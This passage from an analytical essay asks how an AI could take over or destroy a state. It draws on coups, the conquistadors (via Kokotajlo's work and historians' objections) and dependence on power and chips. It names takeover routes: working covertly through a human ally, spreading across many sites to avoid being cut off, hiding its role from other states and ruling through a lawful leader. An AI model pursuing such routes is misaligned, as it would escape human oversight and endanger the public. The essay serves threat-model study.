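An AI might also destroy a state without trying to govern it, which takes far less cooperation. The men who murdered President Moïse of Haiti never controlled a ministry, but they left an already unstable country without a president. An AI could cause enough disorder to do this without officials, judges or recognition, so we could learn almost nothing about its chances from the success rate of coups. But it would harm itself by destroying the power stations and factories that kept it running, so destroying a state makes sense only for an AI that no longer needs them or doesn't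 care whether it survives.

### The conquistadors

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century may be a better comparison than coups, because the conquerors came from outside the states they attacked. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, wrote about three of these conquests for the research group AI Impacts.

| Leader | His own force | Local help | Result |
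|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 men at first and 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors at the final assault | Took the Aztec capital |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | Inca generals, and emperors who ruled as his puppets | Took the capital, but the Spanish completed their control only in 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Allies in local conflicts | Took strategic ports, not whole empires |

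Kokotajlo argued that an AI would not need god-like technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined, to take over. He said that small forces have sometimes conquered large regions with only modest advantages in technology and cunning, even when they knew little about the place and their own leaders were fighting one another. He suggested that a war might be between two groups of people, one with AI advisers, and that the advisers might end up in effect ruling the winning side.

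Kokotajlo expanded on this in a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He described a military takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies who help win the next battle. This is close to Singh's account of coups, in which officers join the side they expect others to join.

Historians dispute the idea that a small force was enough. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall denies that a few outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to a review in Publishers Weekly, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the invasion would have been impossible without native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for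 decades. They gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat to.

Kokotajlo's own figures support the objection, since Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took the Aztec capital. He also said that diplomacy explained much of their success, so he and the historians disagree less about the facts than about whose role to emphasize. If the Tlaxcaltecs were using Cortés against an old enemy, his 500 men don't show how many people it takes to conquer an empire.

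Carballo also explains how the allies misjudged the Spaniards. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually demanded taxes and left the politics and religion of the defeated alone. The allies expected something similar, but they helped bring in an empire that wanted direct control. The Tlaxcaltecs did keep some autonomy under Spain for the rest of the century. People who bargained with an AI might make a similar mistake, because they would judge it by the human rulers they knew.

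The cases have other weaknesses as precedents. Smallpox and an Inca civil war helped the Spaniards, though Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also chose the three cases because they succeeded. When someone in the audience asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions that found little and starved, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. The number of small forces that tried and lost is therefore unknown, so the odds of success are too.

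The conquests show that a newcomer can enter a state by joining one side of a local quarrel. But Cortés could meet the Tlaxcaltec leaders, fight beside them and claim to speak for a king. An AI would have to win allies without a body or a country, or work covertly through a person who had both.

### Power, chips and repair

Even an AI that needed no officials would need electricity. The strike of 1920 cut off Berlin's power within two days, and a data centre without mains electricity can run only until its generators run out of fuel, usually within a few days if none is delivered. People run the power stations, drive the fuel lorries and repair the cables, and any of them could stop working.

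They might not stop, though, because everyone else needs electricity too. In Berlin the strike's organisers had exempted the waterworks and hospitals, but many people lost water anyway. Workers today could cut off a single data centre without harming a city if they knew which one and could reach it. An AI spread over hundreds of sites in many countries would be much harder to isolate.

An AI would have more time to replace its computer chips. If 10% of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have 59% after five years and 35% after ten. So an AI that kept its electricity might have years to find a way of making chips. That would be very hard, because the most advanced chips come mainly from a few factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Netherlands and on skilled workers in many countries.

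This dependence protects people less than it seems to. Engineers who don't share an AI's aims will still keep working if they don't know about the AI or are afraid of losing their own power supply. The dependence also ends once robots can run the power stations and repair the machines. Until then, an AI that openly fought humanity would risk its own survival.

### The states it has not captured

Coup plotters usually need to win in only one country, because foreign governments rarely invade to reverse a coup. Britain helped to defeat Kapp by refusing to recognise him, but Myanmar's generals have survived sanctions with weapons from Russia and support from China. Foreign governments tolerate military rulers because they think they can coexist with them.

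They would have less reason to expect this of an AI. If one captured a government, other states could cut its network connections, stop selling it chips or attack the data centres it ran on. They might hesitate if the captured state had nuclear weapons, or if the AI seemed to be a local problem. Some might make a deal with it against a rival, as the Tlaxcaltecs did with Cortés. If the government hid the AI's role, other states would have little reason to act.

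### Whether coups are the right comparison

An AI would probably need more to hold a state openly today than coup plotters do. Plotters take over a working country whose officials, soldiers and neighbours are used to human rulers, and whose engineers have no reason to think the new government threatens their survival. Even with these advantages, about half of the leaders installed by coups lose power by force. An AI would start without troops, recognition or any way to run a power station, and it would frighten people who would tolerate a military ruler.

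An AI would need less than coups suggest if it only wanted people to leave it alone for a while, or if it wanted to do damage. It would also need less if machines came to do most of a country's physical work, or if it ruled through a lawful leader whom officials already obeyed. Ruling through such a leader would require the least new technology. In 1933, German officials kept working for Hitler, whom the president had appointed chancellor.
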